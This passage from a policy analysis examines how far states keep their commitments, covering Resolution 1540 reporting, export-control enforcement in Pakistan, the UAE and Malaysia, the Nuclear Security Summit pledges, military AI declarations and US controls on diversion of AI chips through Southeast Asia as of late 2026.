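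According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, an X in a field means only that the experts have found evidence of a relevant measure, not that the state has met the requirement. A question mark means that the law or other measure cited may be incomplete or irrelevant. A blank means that there is too little information for either mark. "NA" means that the field does not apply because the state has declared in a binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities.

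If a small country with a busy port passed a law in 2008 punishing unlicensed exports of centrifuge parts and sent the text to the UN committee in New York, it might well receive an X for penalties. The X could remain for years even if the justice ministry never trained a prosecutor and customs never inspected a shipment, because its definition does not require a prosecution. A neighbour whose customs officers stop suspicious cargo under an old smuggling law might have a blank in the same field if its foreign ministry never wrote to the committee.

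The committee describes the matrices as a tool for arranging technical help and talking to governments, and says that they do not measure compliance. The number of Xs in a state's matrix mostly reflects how many controls it has enacted and how diligently it has reported them. Counts from different years may not be comparable, because the committee approved new templates in 2013 and 2017 that were meant to reduce the number of fields. A state's share of completed fields could therefore rise without any change in its law.

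### The review of 2022

The 1540 Committee finished its latest comprehensive review in 2022. Its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023) reported "steady progress" but described full implementation as "a long-term task". In November 2022, the Council had voted unanimously to extend the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032. States' duty to build the controls took effect immediately in 2004, and the committee will have worked on its implementation for 28 years if it serves out that term.

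By the chair's briefing in March 2023, more than eighteen years after the date the Council had requested, 185 of the 193 UN members (96%) had submitted a first report. No state had submitted one during the previous year.

Fewer states had taken the steps that demand more work. The chair counted 142 that had named an official as a point of contact and 38 that had ever submitted a voluntary action plan. Governments had held seven peer reviews, in which they examine each other's practice. These figures are a poor measure of the controls states actually have, since a country with an experienced licensing office may see no use in writing an action plan. They do show that governments will much more readily send a document than let others examine their systems.

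The committee matches states that ask for help with states and organisations that offer it. It received four new requests that needed matching in 2021 and none in 2022, though Madagascar and Sierra Leone asked for support with national events in 2022. One would expect more requests if inability were the main obstacle.

Governments may have had innocent reasons for not requesting help with export controls. The pandemic had disrupted travel and training, and many governments arrange help directly with the United States, the European Union or Japan. A ministry that cannot draft an export law may also struggle to write a good request for help with one. But some governments surely failed to ask because they gave export controls a lower priority than hospitals and roads, and an offer of free training would not have changed that.

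### How far enforcement trails the law

The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, publishes the Peddling Peril Index to grade every country, which the committee will not do. The 2023/2024 edition covers 200 countries, territories and entities with data gathered in 2022 and 2023. Albright and his co-authors use 104 indicators. Most add points, nine subtract points, and five give extra credit. The staff also add or subtract points on their own judgement in two rounds.

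The indicators fall into five areas, and their weights greatly affect the ranking. Out of a maximum of 1,300 points, enforcement and the prevention of "proliferation financing" (payments for weapons-related goods) count for 400 each, legislation and the ability to monitor trade for 200 each, and international commitments for 100.

| Area | Points available | Average share earned | Average points |
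|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing proliferation financing | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Enforcement | 400 | 42% | 168 |
| Legislation | 200 | 63% | 126 |
| Monitoring and detecting trade | 200 | 54% | 108 |
| International commitment | 100 | 58% | 58 |

The last column adds up to 580, one point above the published average of 579, so the weights are probably right. A country with full marks for its laws and zero for everything else would score 200, about 15% of the maximum.

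On average, governments earned 63% of the points for having laws and 42% for enforcing them. Enforcement should score lower if passing a law is easier than staffing an office to enforce it. The two percentages come from different lists of questions, so they do not show that states enforce two-thirds of their laws. Harder questions about enforcement would have widened the gap even if no country had acted differently.

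Missing evidence may also lower the enforcement score. Laws are usually public, but a customs service may keep its investigations secret. Albright and colleagues dropped many possible indicators because governments do not publish the data. They interviewed experts who knew about more than 60 of the countries, but they sent no questionnaires and did not visit the countries. A licensing office that quietly talks companies out of bad sales would get less credit than one that announces its prosecutions.

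The index also relies partly on what governments say about themselves, because it draws on the 1540 matrices. But claims about legislation were generally checked against the original legal texts, many of them in translation, which is more reliable than counting Xs in the matrices. Only 76 of the 200 states and entities in the index had an export control law covering both nuclear goods and nuclear-related dual-use goods, and Morocco was the only addition since the 2021 edition. Most still had no adequate law nearly two decades after the Council ordered every state to control such exports.

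The average score rose from 546 points in 2021 to 579 about two years later, a gain of 2.5% of the available points. Small changes in method make exact comparison difficult, but scores also rose on the 99 indicators that had stayed the same.

Outside assessors apply different standards. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* credits many countries that belong to all four main supplier groups, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, with effective export controls. Albright and his co-authors complain that some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group enforce their laws far better than others. Even France, which ranked first in their assessment, scored only 83% of the maximum. Both sources still put the established suppliers well ahead of most other states. The Hiroshima report identified few notable developments in national systems during 2022.

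### Capacity or interest?

*Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth, 2011) examines why some states adopt these controls and others do not. One explanation is that some states lack the capacity, as in Chayes and Chayes's argument about treaties. A competing explanation is that states have different security interests. A state that fears a neighbour's nuclear programme, or depends on an ally that does, has a reason to spend money on export controls, while one that sees the issue as other countries' problem has very little.

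Developed countries score higher than developing ones in the Peddling Peril Index, which offers some support for the view that capacity helps explain which states build controls. But rich countries also make more of the goods used in weapons programmes, so they had reason to regulate them earlier. Many are allies of the United States, and many had joined the supplier groups before 2004. Because these traits largely track wealth, any of them could also explain the higher scores.

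Albright and his co-authors divide countries by what they trade. Among the 56 that can supply a significant part of a weapons programme, 36 earned at least two-thirds of the points. Among the 58 that smugglers might use for trans-shipment, 25 earned at least half, up from 15 in the previous edition. Only six of the remaining 86 earned at least half. Many of those 86 are small, poor countries that lack the means to build a control system and have little reason to have one. A government with one small port and no machine-tool industry may reasonably spend its money elsewhere unless smugglers start using the port.

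It is easier to separate the two explanations by following individual governments over time, particularly those that the Khan affair had embarrassed.

### Pakistan

Pakistan's parliament passed an export control act in September 2004, five months after UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The act covers goods and technology related to nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and allows prison sentences of up to 14 years. The government issued control lists in October 2005. In 2007 it set up a licensing office, the Strategic Export Control Division, within the Foreign Ministry.

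Pakistan hurried to pass the law because Khan's confession had made it the best-known source of illicit nuclear technology in the world, and the government badly needed to show other countries, above all the United States, that the trade was over. The resolution gave the law an international purpose that was less humiliating than atoning for the scandal, but the scandal would probably have forced Pakistan to pass a similar law anyway.

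Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned Khan the day after the confession. The authorities kept Khan under house arrest for five years and did not let foreign investigators question him directly. House arrest stopped him from trading, which matters most for compliance, but a trial would have revealed who else had known. The government maintained that he had acted alone. Khan later said that the army had known about at least one shipment to North Korea. The government denied this.

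If Khan was right, an export control act would not have been enough, because a licensing officer who can refuse a private company is in no position to refuse the army. China's ten licensing officials had a similar but less severe problem with large state companies.

Pakistan has published so little about refusals and prosecutions that outsiders cannot say with confidence when it first enforced the act. Neither Pakistan nor China is among the 50 highest scorers in the Peddling Peril Index, so neither scored higher than Brazil's 793 points.

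### The United Arab Emirates

Dubai attracted Khan's associates for the same reasons it attracted legitimate traders. It had a large port, free zones and light paperwork, and Iran was just across the water. Parts made in Malaysia passed through Dubai on their way to Libya. In October 2003, Western governments had the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying one such cargo, diverted to Italy.

The UAE did not pass an export control law after that seizure, after Khan's confession, or in the first three years of Resolution 1540. In February 2007 the US Commerce Department proposed tighter licensing of American exports to a new category of countries, those through which controlled goods were diverted to others. The proposal named no country, but people in the trade could easily guess that it was aimed at Dubai. The UAE adopted its export control law that August.

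The United States never completed the new category, so the threat seems to have worked without being carried out. It was also a much larger threat than anything in Resolution 1540. A state that ignored the 1540 Committee risked having blank entries in a table, but a re-exporting economy would lose part of its business if it lost easy access to American goods.

The UAE set up the body in charge of its 2007 law in 2009. By then it had another incentive to control exports, because it wanted to build nuclear power stations and was negotiating a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Members of Congress had asked about goods passing through Dubai to Iran. In 2010 an Emirati official said that the authorities had closed about 40 companies over dangerous goods and breaches of UN sanctions. This is the earliest sign of large-scale enforcement, but the evidence is the government's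 own account, and the closures may have been based more on the sanctions than on the 2007 law.

Money was not the obstacle for the UAE, which could have hired a complete licensing office from abroad in 2004 for less than the price of one reactor component. By 2024 it ranked 36th in the Peddling Peril Index, which ranks countries by the strength of their strategic trade controls, ahead of Israel and Poland.

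### Malaysia

The centrifuge parts on the *BBC China* came from a factory run by Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company. The company said it had not known what the parts were for, and in 2004 Malaysian police concluded that it had broken no law. The police may well have been right. The problem was that Malaysia had customs rules but no general law requiring an engineering firm to get a licence to export unfamiliar aluminium tubes.

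Malaysia nevertheless waited six years to build export controls. It detained Khan's business associate, the Sri Lankan trader Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, without trial under a security law, but this left the gap in its controls open. Malaysia relied on electronics exports and competed with Singapore for shipping, so it had reason to worry about extra paperwork. The United States also had more pressing concerns in Dubai.

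Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, days before Prime Minister Najib Razak went to Washington for the first Nuclear Security Summit and a meeting with President Obama. The timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence. China had also finished its missile export control list just before a visit. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry runs Malaysia's permit system, which began operating in 2011. In March of that year, police reported seizing suspected weapons-related equipment at Port Klang from a ship bound from China to Iran.

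| | Export control law | Licensing body or permits | First known enforcement | Index rank, 2023/2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | September 2004 | 2007 | No reliable public date | Outside the top 50 |
| United Arab Emirates | August 2007 | 2009 | 2010, company closures | 36th |
| Malaysia | April 2010 | 2011 | March 2011, seizure at Port Klang | 40th |

The dates when the three governments acted follow outside pressure much more closely than legal duty. All three had the same duty from the same day, so that duty cannot explain why Pakistan acted within five months and another government took six years. Capacity does not explain why Pakistan legislated first either, since it was the poorest of the three.

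Pakistan took about three years to go from a law to a licensing office, the UAE about two, and Malaysia one at most. The UAE and Malaysia, which are richer, now rank well above Pakistan in the index. This pattern suggests that pressure gets a law passed, and that money and administrative skill then have more influence on how soon the state applies it. Three countries are too few to prove this. Malaysia may have been quick in 2011 because it had spent years preparing, and the index may undervalue Pakistan's system because so little of it is public.

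Resolution 1540 probably had a less direct effect. American diplomats could present their demand as an international one, not just an American one, and governments could tell their exporters that the UN required the new forms. Without such pressure, Malaysia did not carry out its duty under the resolution for six years.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

The meeting that Najib attended was the first of four summits where world leaders discussed how to keep nuclear material from terrorists. They met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The promises they made were purely voluntary, and the summits created no new treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Security Summits* explains that the organisers encouraged each government to bring a "house gift", the diplomats' term for a national commitment to a specific action.

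The Seoul summit introduced the "gift basket", a joint statement in which willing countries promised to work together on one problem, such as the security of material in transit. Arms Control Association and Partnership for Global Security (2015) praise it as one of the most important innovations of the process. No single government could block a basket, so 20 or 30 countries could go further than the most reluctant country would accept in an agreement that needed everyone's consent. However, the reluctant country made no promise under this arrangement.

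Many house gifts were concrete. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists promises by Canada, Chile and Ukraine to give up highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, and one by Mexico to convert a research reactor to uranium that cannot be used in one. At The Hague, Japan pledged to eliminate more than 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. If a country reports honestly, it is much easier to tell whether it still has such material than whether it has "strengthened" its export controls.

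### Four-fifths fulfilled

Governments kept most of the promises they made at the first Nuclear Security Summit. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015) reports that they had completed about 60% within a year. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) reports that they had completed about 80% of the 67 commitments, made by 30 leaders, by March 2012. Since this figure counts only completed promises, some of the other 13 or so were presumably late rather than abandoned.

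The total number of promises depends on who is counting. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put it at "over 50" commitments by 29 countries. If a government promises in one sentence to remove its uranium and join a convention, an analyst can count that as one promise or two, and splitting promises that are easy to keep raises the success rate.

The main counts came from two American organisations, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, with grants from Carnegie and other foundations. Both wanted the summits to succeed. In March 2016 the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016) warned that the world was about to lose an effective tool. Such advocates have reason to present the record favourably, but also to embarrass governments that fall behind. Their country profiles let others check the claims. Davenport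 (2012), who helped produce the 80% figure, stressed on the day of its release that much work remained to secure nuclear material.

A weakness in this evidence is that governments often reported their own success. Italy and Belgium, for example, announced in 2014 that they had kept their 2012 promises to eliminate some of their material, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Self-reporting is not very worrying for a shipment of uranium, because the receiving country also knows whether it arrived. But there may be nobody to contradict a government that says it has kept a promise to improve training or regulations.

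The later totals are less informative. The Arms Control Association's *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits* credits 53 states with more than 935 actions over the four summits, or about 18 each. That is a lot of activity, but calculating a compliance rate would also require the number of promises that governments failed to keep. An action could also be anything from emptying a storage vault to hosting a workshop.

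### Dates, money and the next meeting

Voluntary promises made at the summits did well, even though a binding resolution had left most states without an adequate export law, because the summits had three things that the resolution lacked. Many promises came with a date. The United States and others offered money and technical help. Every leader also knew that the same people would meet again in two years, and that it would be awkward to arrive with nothing to report.

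Ukraine promised in 2010 to remove its highly enriched uranium by the next summit. The United States helped pay for the work and for new research equipment, and the last of the material left in March 2012, just before leaders met in Seoul. The timing strongly suggests that the summit sped up the removal, but it doesn't show whether the summit or the money would have done so alone.

The promises to remove uranium were also easier to carry out. To remove uranium from a research reactor, a government has to deal with one laboratory, a shipping contractor and a foreign buyer, whereas an export control system has to cover every company that might sell a controlled part, such as a valve. The high success rate of the removal promises therefore gives little reason to expect the same of pledges that depend on controls.

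The gift baskets, which were joint statements by groups of countries, were a harder test of whether states keep voluntary commitments. In The Hague, 35 countries committed to applying IAEA principles and recommendations on nuclear security, which can mean rewriting national rules, training guards and inspecting sites. This work could take a decade after signing, and governments that signed the same statement could put very different amounts of effort into it.

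### Had they planned it anyway?

The most serious objection to the 80% figure is that governments chose their own promises. A sensible adviser would choose something already under way, preferably nearly finished, and present it as a promise at the summit. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised the same doubt about treaties.

Russia shut down a plutonium production reactor during the week of the 2010 summit, a contribution it seems to have planned already. It had agreed with the United States years earlier to close its last such reactors, and closing one takes more than a few days' notice. The summit may have influenced the choice of week, but it did not cause the closure.

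No one has established how many of the 67 promises were of this kind. If half of the 54 that governments kept were, the summit would deserve credit for 27 actions, or 40% of everything promised. That is much less striking than 80%, but still a large result for a meeting that could not compel anybody. If nine in ten were, the summit would deserve credit for about five actions.

A promise to do something already planned can still have some value. Projects to move nuclear material are delayed for years by contracts, transport permits and changes of government, and a president's public promise gives officials a reason to put the promised project first. Moving a shipment up by two years leaves two fewer years in which someone could steal the uranium. A careful study would measure this effect by comparing each project's schedule before the summit with its completion date.

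The end of the summits in 2016 offered another way to test whether the regular meetings had been driving the work. If they had, then once leaders no longer had to face each other, they should have made few or no new promises and slowed down on unfinished ones. Projects that were going ahead regardless of the meetings should have continued at about the same pace.

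## State pledges on military AI and AI chips, 2023 to 2026

At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Any willing government could endorse it, an approach similar to the joint "gift basket" pledges at the nuclear security summits. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a legal commentary from West Point, counted 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) reported 47 later that month, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 in March 2024. The declaration set no deadlines, unlike many of the pledges to give up uranium.

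The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia have each assured the United States that advanced American chips will not reach China through their territory. The United States can stop selling chips to a government that breaks this promise, but it has no similar leverage over one that ignores its promises on military AI.

### What endorsing states agreed to do

The final text of November 2023 contains ten measures. *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises them using the words "requires" and "mandates". Those words are too strong, because the document is non-binding and sets out what states "should" do.

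Suppose a navy buys a patrol boat that steers itself and picks out suspicious vessels. Under the declaration, lawyers should check that the navy can use the boat lawfully, and a senior official should oversee its development and deployment because a mistake could kill people. Engineers should define the boat's purpose, keep records that other defence staff can audit, and test it throughout its service life. The navy should train crews, and it should be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage the boat or switch it off.

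The off switch may be the hardest part. An enemy who jams the radio link also blocks the order to stop, so engineers would have to make the boat stop by itself whenever it loses contact. But a navy at war may want the boat to keep going when jammed. The navy therefore has the most reason to drop this safeguard in the kind of fighting where a malfunction would do the most harm.

Nearly everything in the declaration depends on controls. A defence minister can sign it quickly, but keeping it requires lawyers who understand software, independent testers, and commanders willing to keep a system out of service until it passes testing.

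### Which states had the procedures

The United States had most of the controls the declaration called for before it asked other states to sign. A Pentagon directive had required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons since 2012, and the Defense Department updated it three weeks before the State Department presented the declaration. American military lawyers had reviewed new weapons since the 1970s. For the United States, which wrote it, the declaration was therefore close to the undemanding kind of agreement that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described.

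Many other endorsers already had a legal duty to review weapons under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, but far fewer had a known procedure for doing so. Scholars have usually counted about twenty states with such a procedure, including Sweden, the Netherlands, Australia and Britain, though others may review weapons without publishing how.

The U.S. State Department's (2023) list of endorsers also includes San Marino, Malawi and Libya. San Marino has almost no armed forces, so it can keep its pledge without taking any action. Libya's forces answer to rival authorities in the west and east of the country, so a government in Tripoli could hardly oversee all of them, even if it sincerely meant to keep the pledge.

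Britain is the clearest example of an endorser that has since published detailed rules. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued a policy on dependable AI that requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for it. The declaration may deserve little credit for this policy, though, because Britain had already adopted principles for military AI in 2022.

Endorsing states also agreed to release "appropriate" information about what they had done, but each state decides what is appropriate. The declaration created no committee to collect reports, so there is no equivalent of the 1540 matrices. Outsiders can check whether a government has signed and published a policy, but test results, legal opinions and refusals by senior officials are normally secret. A published policy doesn't reliably show what a military does, since a government may not apply its policy and an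 army without a published one may still test its drones carefully.

The State Department began to organise help for states to carry out the measures. According to Akin Gump, 161 participants from 60 countries attended its first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024 and planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Chayes and Chayes would have approved of such help, but most endorsing states had already promised to carry out the measures.

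### The REAIM summits

The Hague meeting was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Its host and participants issued a statement separate from the American declaration, and two more summits followed.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
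| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 by July | No | No |

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 85 countries attended in A Coruña, so fewer than half signed on the day. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the 45 countries that had signed by the summer. They include Ukraine and Pakistan, which both have recent experience of drone warfare. At least ten governments on the State Department's 2023 list are missing, including Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia.

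The REAIM (2026) document contains 20 principles. Signatories affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They also agree to share information on how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", an exception that a defence ministry could use to withhold almost anything.

Fewer governments may have signed partly because the text was more specific, since governments sign vague documents more readily. The United States was absent partly because the Trump administration was wary of international limits on AI in general. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, doubted there would be a fourth summit and argued that any future one would have to do more than produce documents. The nuclear summits had worked partly because leaders knew they would meet again and have to report, and governments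 will not face that pressure without a fourth REAIM meeting.

### Human control, from Lima to Shenzhen

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. A leader can largely keep this promise without outside help by refusing to let a machine order a launch, so the lack of a monitoring system is less of an obstacle than it is for pledges about missile parts.

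However, the promise covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the information behind it. If software wrongly reports 40 incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision, but based largely on the software's report. A 2022 American policy document went further and also kept a human involved in actions critical to "informing" the decision. The first draft of the Political Declaration had a similar clause, but the United States removed it before the final version.

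Two years later the two countries apparently extended the idea to conventional war. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same answer he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first promise would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but the second might cover only the order to start an offensive, which no army is known to leave to software.

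Xi's reported words were more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Until both governments publish the same text, it is unclear what would count as a breach. Even then, foreign observers could rarely tell whether an officer had weighed a strike or merely approved what appeared on a screen.

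### A hotline without a threshold

Trump and Xi had announced a more practical measure in September 2026, after a summit in Washington. The White House said the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and "agreed to establish" a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents this alongside the Chinese statement, which refers to AI incidents but otherwise agrees closely. The two countries had therefore pledged to build a control, but neither statement gave a date for opening the channel.

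Expectations were modest from the start. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes Bessent as saying the two sides still had to discuss protocols and agree on the leading dangers.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described what the planned channel still lacks in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first need a domestic system that requires big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and find technical staff to handle the messages.

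If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, the company would have to notice and tell the US government before anyone could use a hotline to Beijing. A US official would then have to decide that the break-in met the threshold for a call, and a Chinese official would have to answer and believe the explanation. If the company took a week to notice, the call would come a week late, however well both governments staffed the hotline.

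The United States and China already have some rules for reporting incidents. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026, and China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025. Neither rule was written for warning a foreign rival. An existing line of communication can also go unanswered, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

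Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In Shenzhen, the leaders pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. On the public evidence, the channel was still only a declared control at the end of November.

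Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quoted, thought September's results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. If so, more technical staff would not help much. But a warning about a runaway agent helps both governments, and neither loses much by sending one unless it reveals a secret. Once the channel exists, it is therefore easier to keep than a limit on weapons.

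### What the Gulf states promised

In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the UAE agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion, meaning transfer to a buyer or use that the United States had not approved. The UAE has had a general export control law since 2007. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States. The White House said the partnership would give the kingdom American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence.

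The more specific obligations applied to companies. The day after the Saudi signing, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed firms, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not list them.

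These licence conditions should not count as evidence that the Emirati or Saudi government has kept its word. G42 has to satisfy an American licensing office whatever the Emirati government does. If G42 fails, the United States can refuse the next shipment without proving that any minister knew. The conditions also bind only the company that holds the licence, whereas a government's promise covers every trader in its free zones.

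Outsiders cannot see the reports the two firms send to Washington, so they cannot tell how many chips are where they should be. The best-documented cases of chip diversion involve Southeast Asia instead.

### Malaysia's permit to leave

Malaysia acted quickly when its access to chips was threatened. In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the United States was drafting limits on AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later, Malaysia used its 2010 trade law to require a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country, including chips only passing through. That October, it signed a trade agreement that would commit it to align with American export controls.

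The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* confirms the July 2025 date. The newspaper's later report, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), dates the measure to July 2026, probably by mistake.

The permit was weak because Malaysia did not require a licence to import the chips, and data centres did not have to tell the government who used them. The permit office therefore learned only about exporters who chose to apply. Suppose companies import 10,000 chips and a year later 9,000 are in the racks. Without import records, an inspector who counts the 9,000 would not know that 1,000 are missing.

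In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. That November American prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Much of this alleged conduct came before the permit rule, so the charges provide little evidence about whether the rule worked.

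The larger test came in November 2026, when a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with ties to Nvidia's chief executive, drew attention to its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Investigators suspected that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. On 10 November Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had requested an investigation. Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips. It added that its officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but that these visits were routine and did not clear the company.

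As of 18 November, Johari had still seen no documents proving a re-export, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). His deputy told parliament the next day that the government would review past shipments with customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). On 1 December, Johari asked Washington for a list of companies importing Nvidia chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

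That admission supports inability as the explanation for any chips that got out, since a customs service with no list of importers can do little to stop them. But Malaysia had known about the smuggling allegations for well over a year and had chosen to control only chip exports. It also had a strong commercial reason not to restrict data centres. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reported that data centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. People in the industry estimated that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity served the Chinese market.

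Malaysia responded faster after the United States blacklisted several companies in the region, pledging to tell data centres not to host them or sell them services. Second Finance Minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said his government had not approved the chip shipments in question. Sending the chips abroad without approval broke Malaysia's permit rule if it happened after July 2025, but before then it may have broken no specific Malaysian rule on AI chips.

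### Washington's own controls

A Chinese company can also use a chip that stays in Malaysia by renting it over the internet, which leaves customs officers nothing to inspect. In mid-November 2026, BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule meant to close this gap (BIS 2026). It took effect on 19 November.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's two main licence requirements. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. They also need one to send the chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries.

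The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Chips at linked sites are counted together so that an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings.

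Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that, under the rule, the seller is also presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre withholds information about its customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) more cautiously describes the refusal as a red flag that the seller must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, an operator that wants chips has to find out who its customers are. This requirement is a sensible answer to China's excuse over the ring magnets, that nobody had told its leaders.

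| Control | Imposed by | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit to send American AI chips out of Malaysia | Malaysia | In force since July 2025 |
| Data centres declare chips under US controls | Malaysia | Planned, with a data centre bill expected in 2027 |
| Security and reporting conditions on G42 and Humain | United States, through export approvals | Announced in November 2025 |
| Customer checks and a 49% cap on Chinese business | Nvidia, on its cloud partners | Reported in November 2026 |
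| Licences for advanced chips sent to five countries | United States | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for large-scale service to Chinese companies | United States | In force, with 90 days for existing services |

Only the first two rows list a host government's own controls, and one of those is still a plan. In November, Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of data centres' Chinese customers. An analyst told The Star this was understandable, because confidentiality agreements bound most operators, and operators that rent out only buildings and power may not know who uses the chips.

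### What the power to withhold changes

American leverage over chips has produced a permit rule within days of a press report and a promise to comply within a week of new licensing requirements. The military AI pledges have no comparable leverage behind them, since no government loses access to chips for failing to test a drone. The United States might have pressed its allies to carry out the declaration, but it did not itself endorse the latest REAIM document.

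Chips are also easier to check than military conduct. An inspector can compare chips' serial numbers with sales records, but nobody can count the strikes in which an officer paid proper attention. So a better record on chips would not show that leverage alone was the cause.

The power to withhold goods also works only if the supplier is willing to use it. Singapore said it had "received limited information or assistance" from American authorities when it investigated Megaspeed in 2025. Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for not having blacklisted the company, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. Meanwhile, the United States was licensing sales of Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, to China. Malaysian officials could reasonably have been unsure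 how strictly Washington wanted them to police a trade that it partly allowed.

The US government also has much of the information that Malaysia lacks. American sellers know whom they shipped to, and shipments to US-based recipients exempt from the new licences must be reported every month. Giving Johari a usable list would take little effort and would remove his best excuse. Existing data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain licences. The number that apply will give the first rough idea of how much of this business there was.

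## AI developers' pledges to governments, 2023 to 2025

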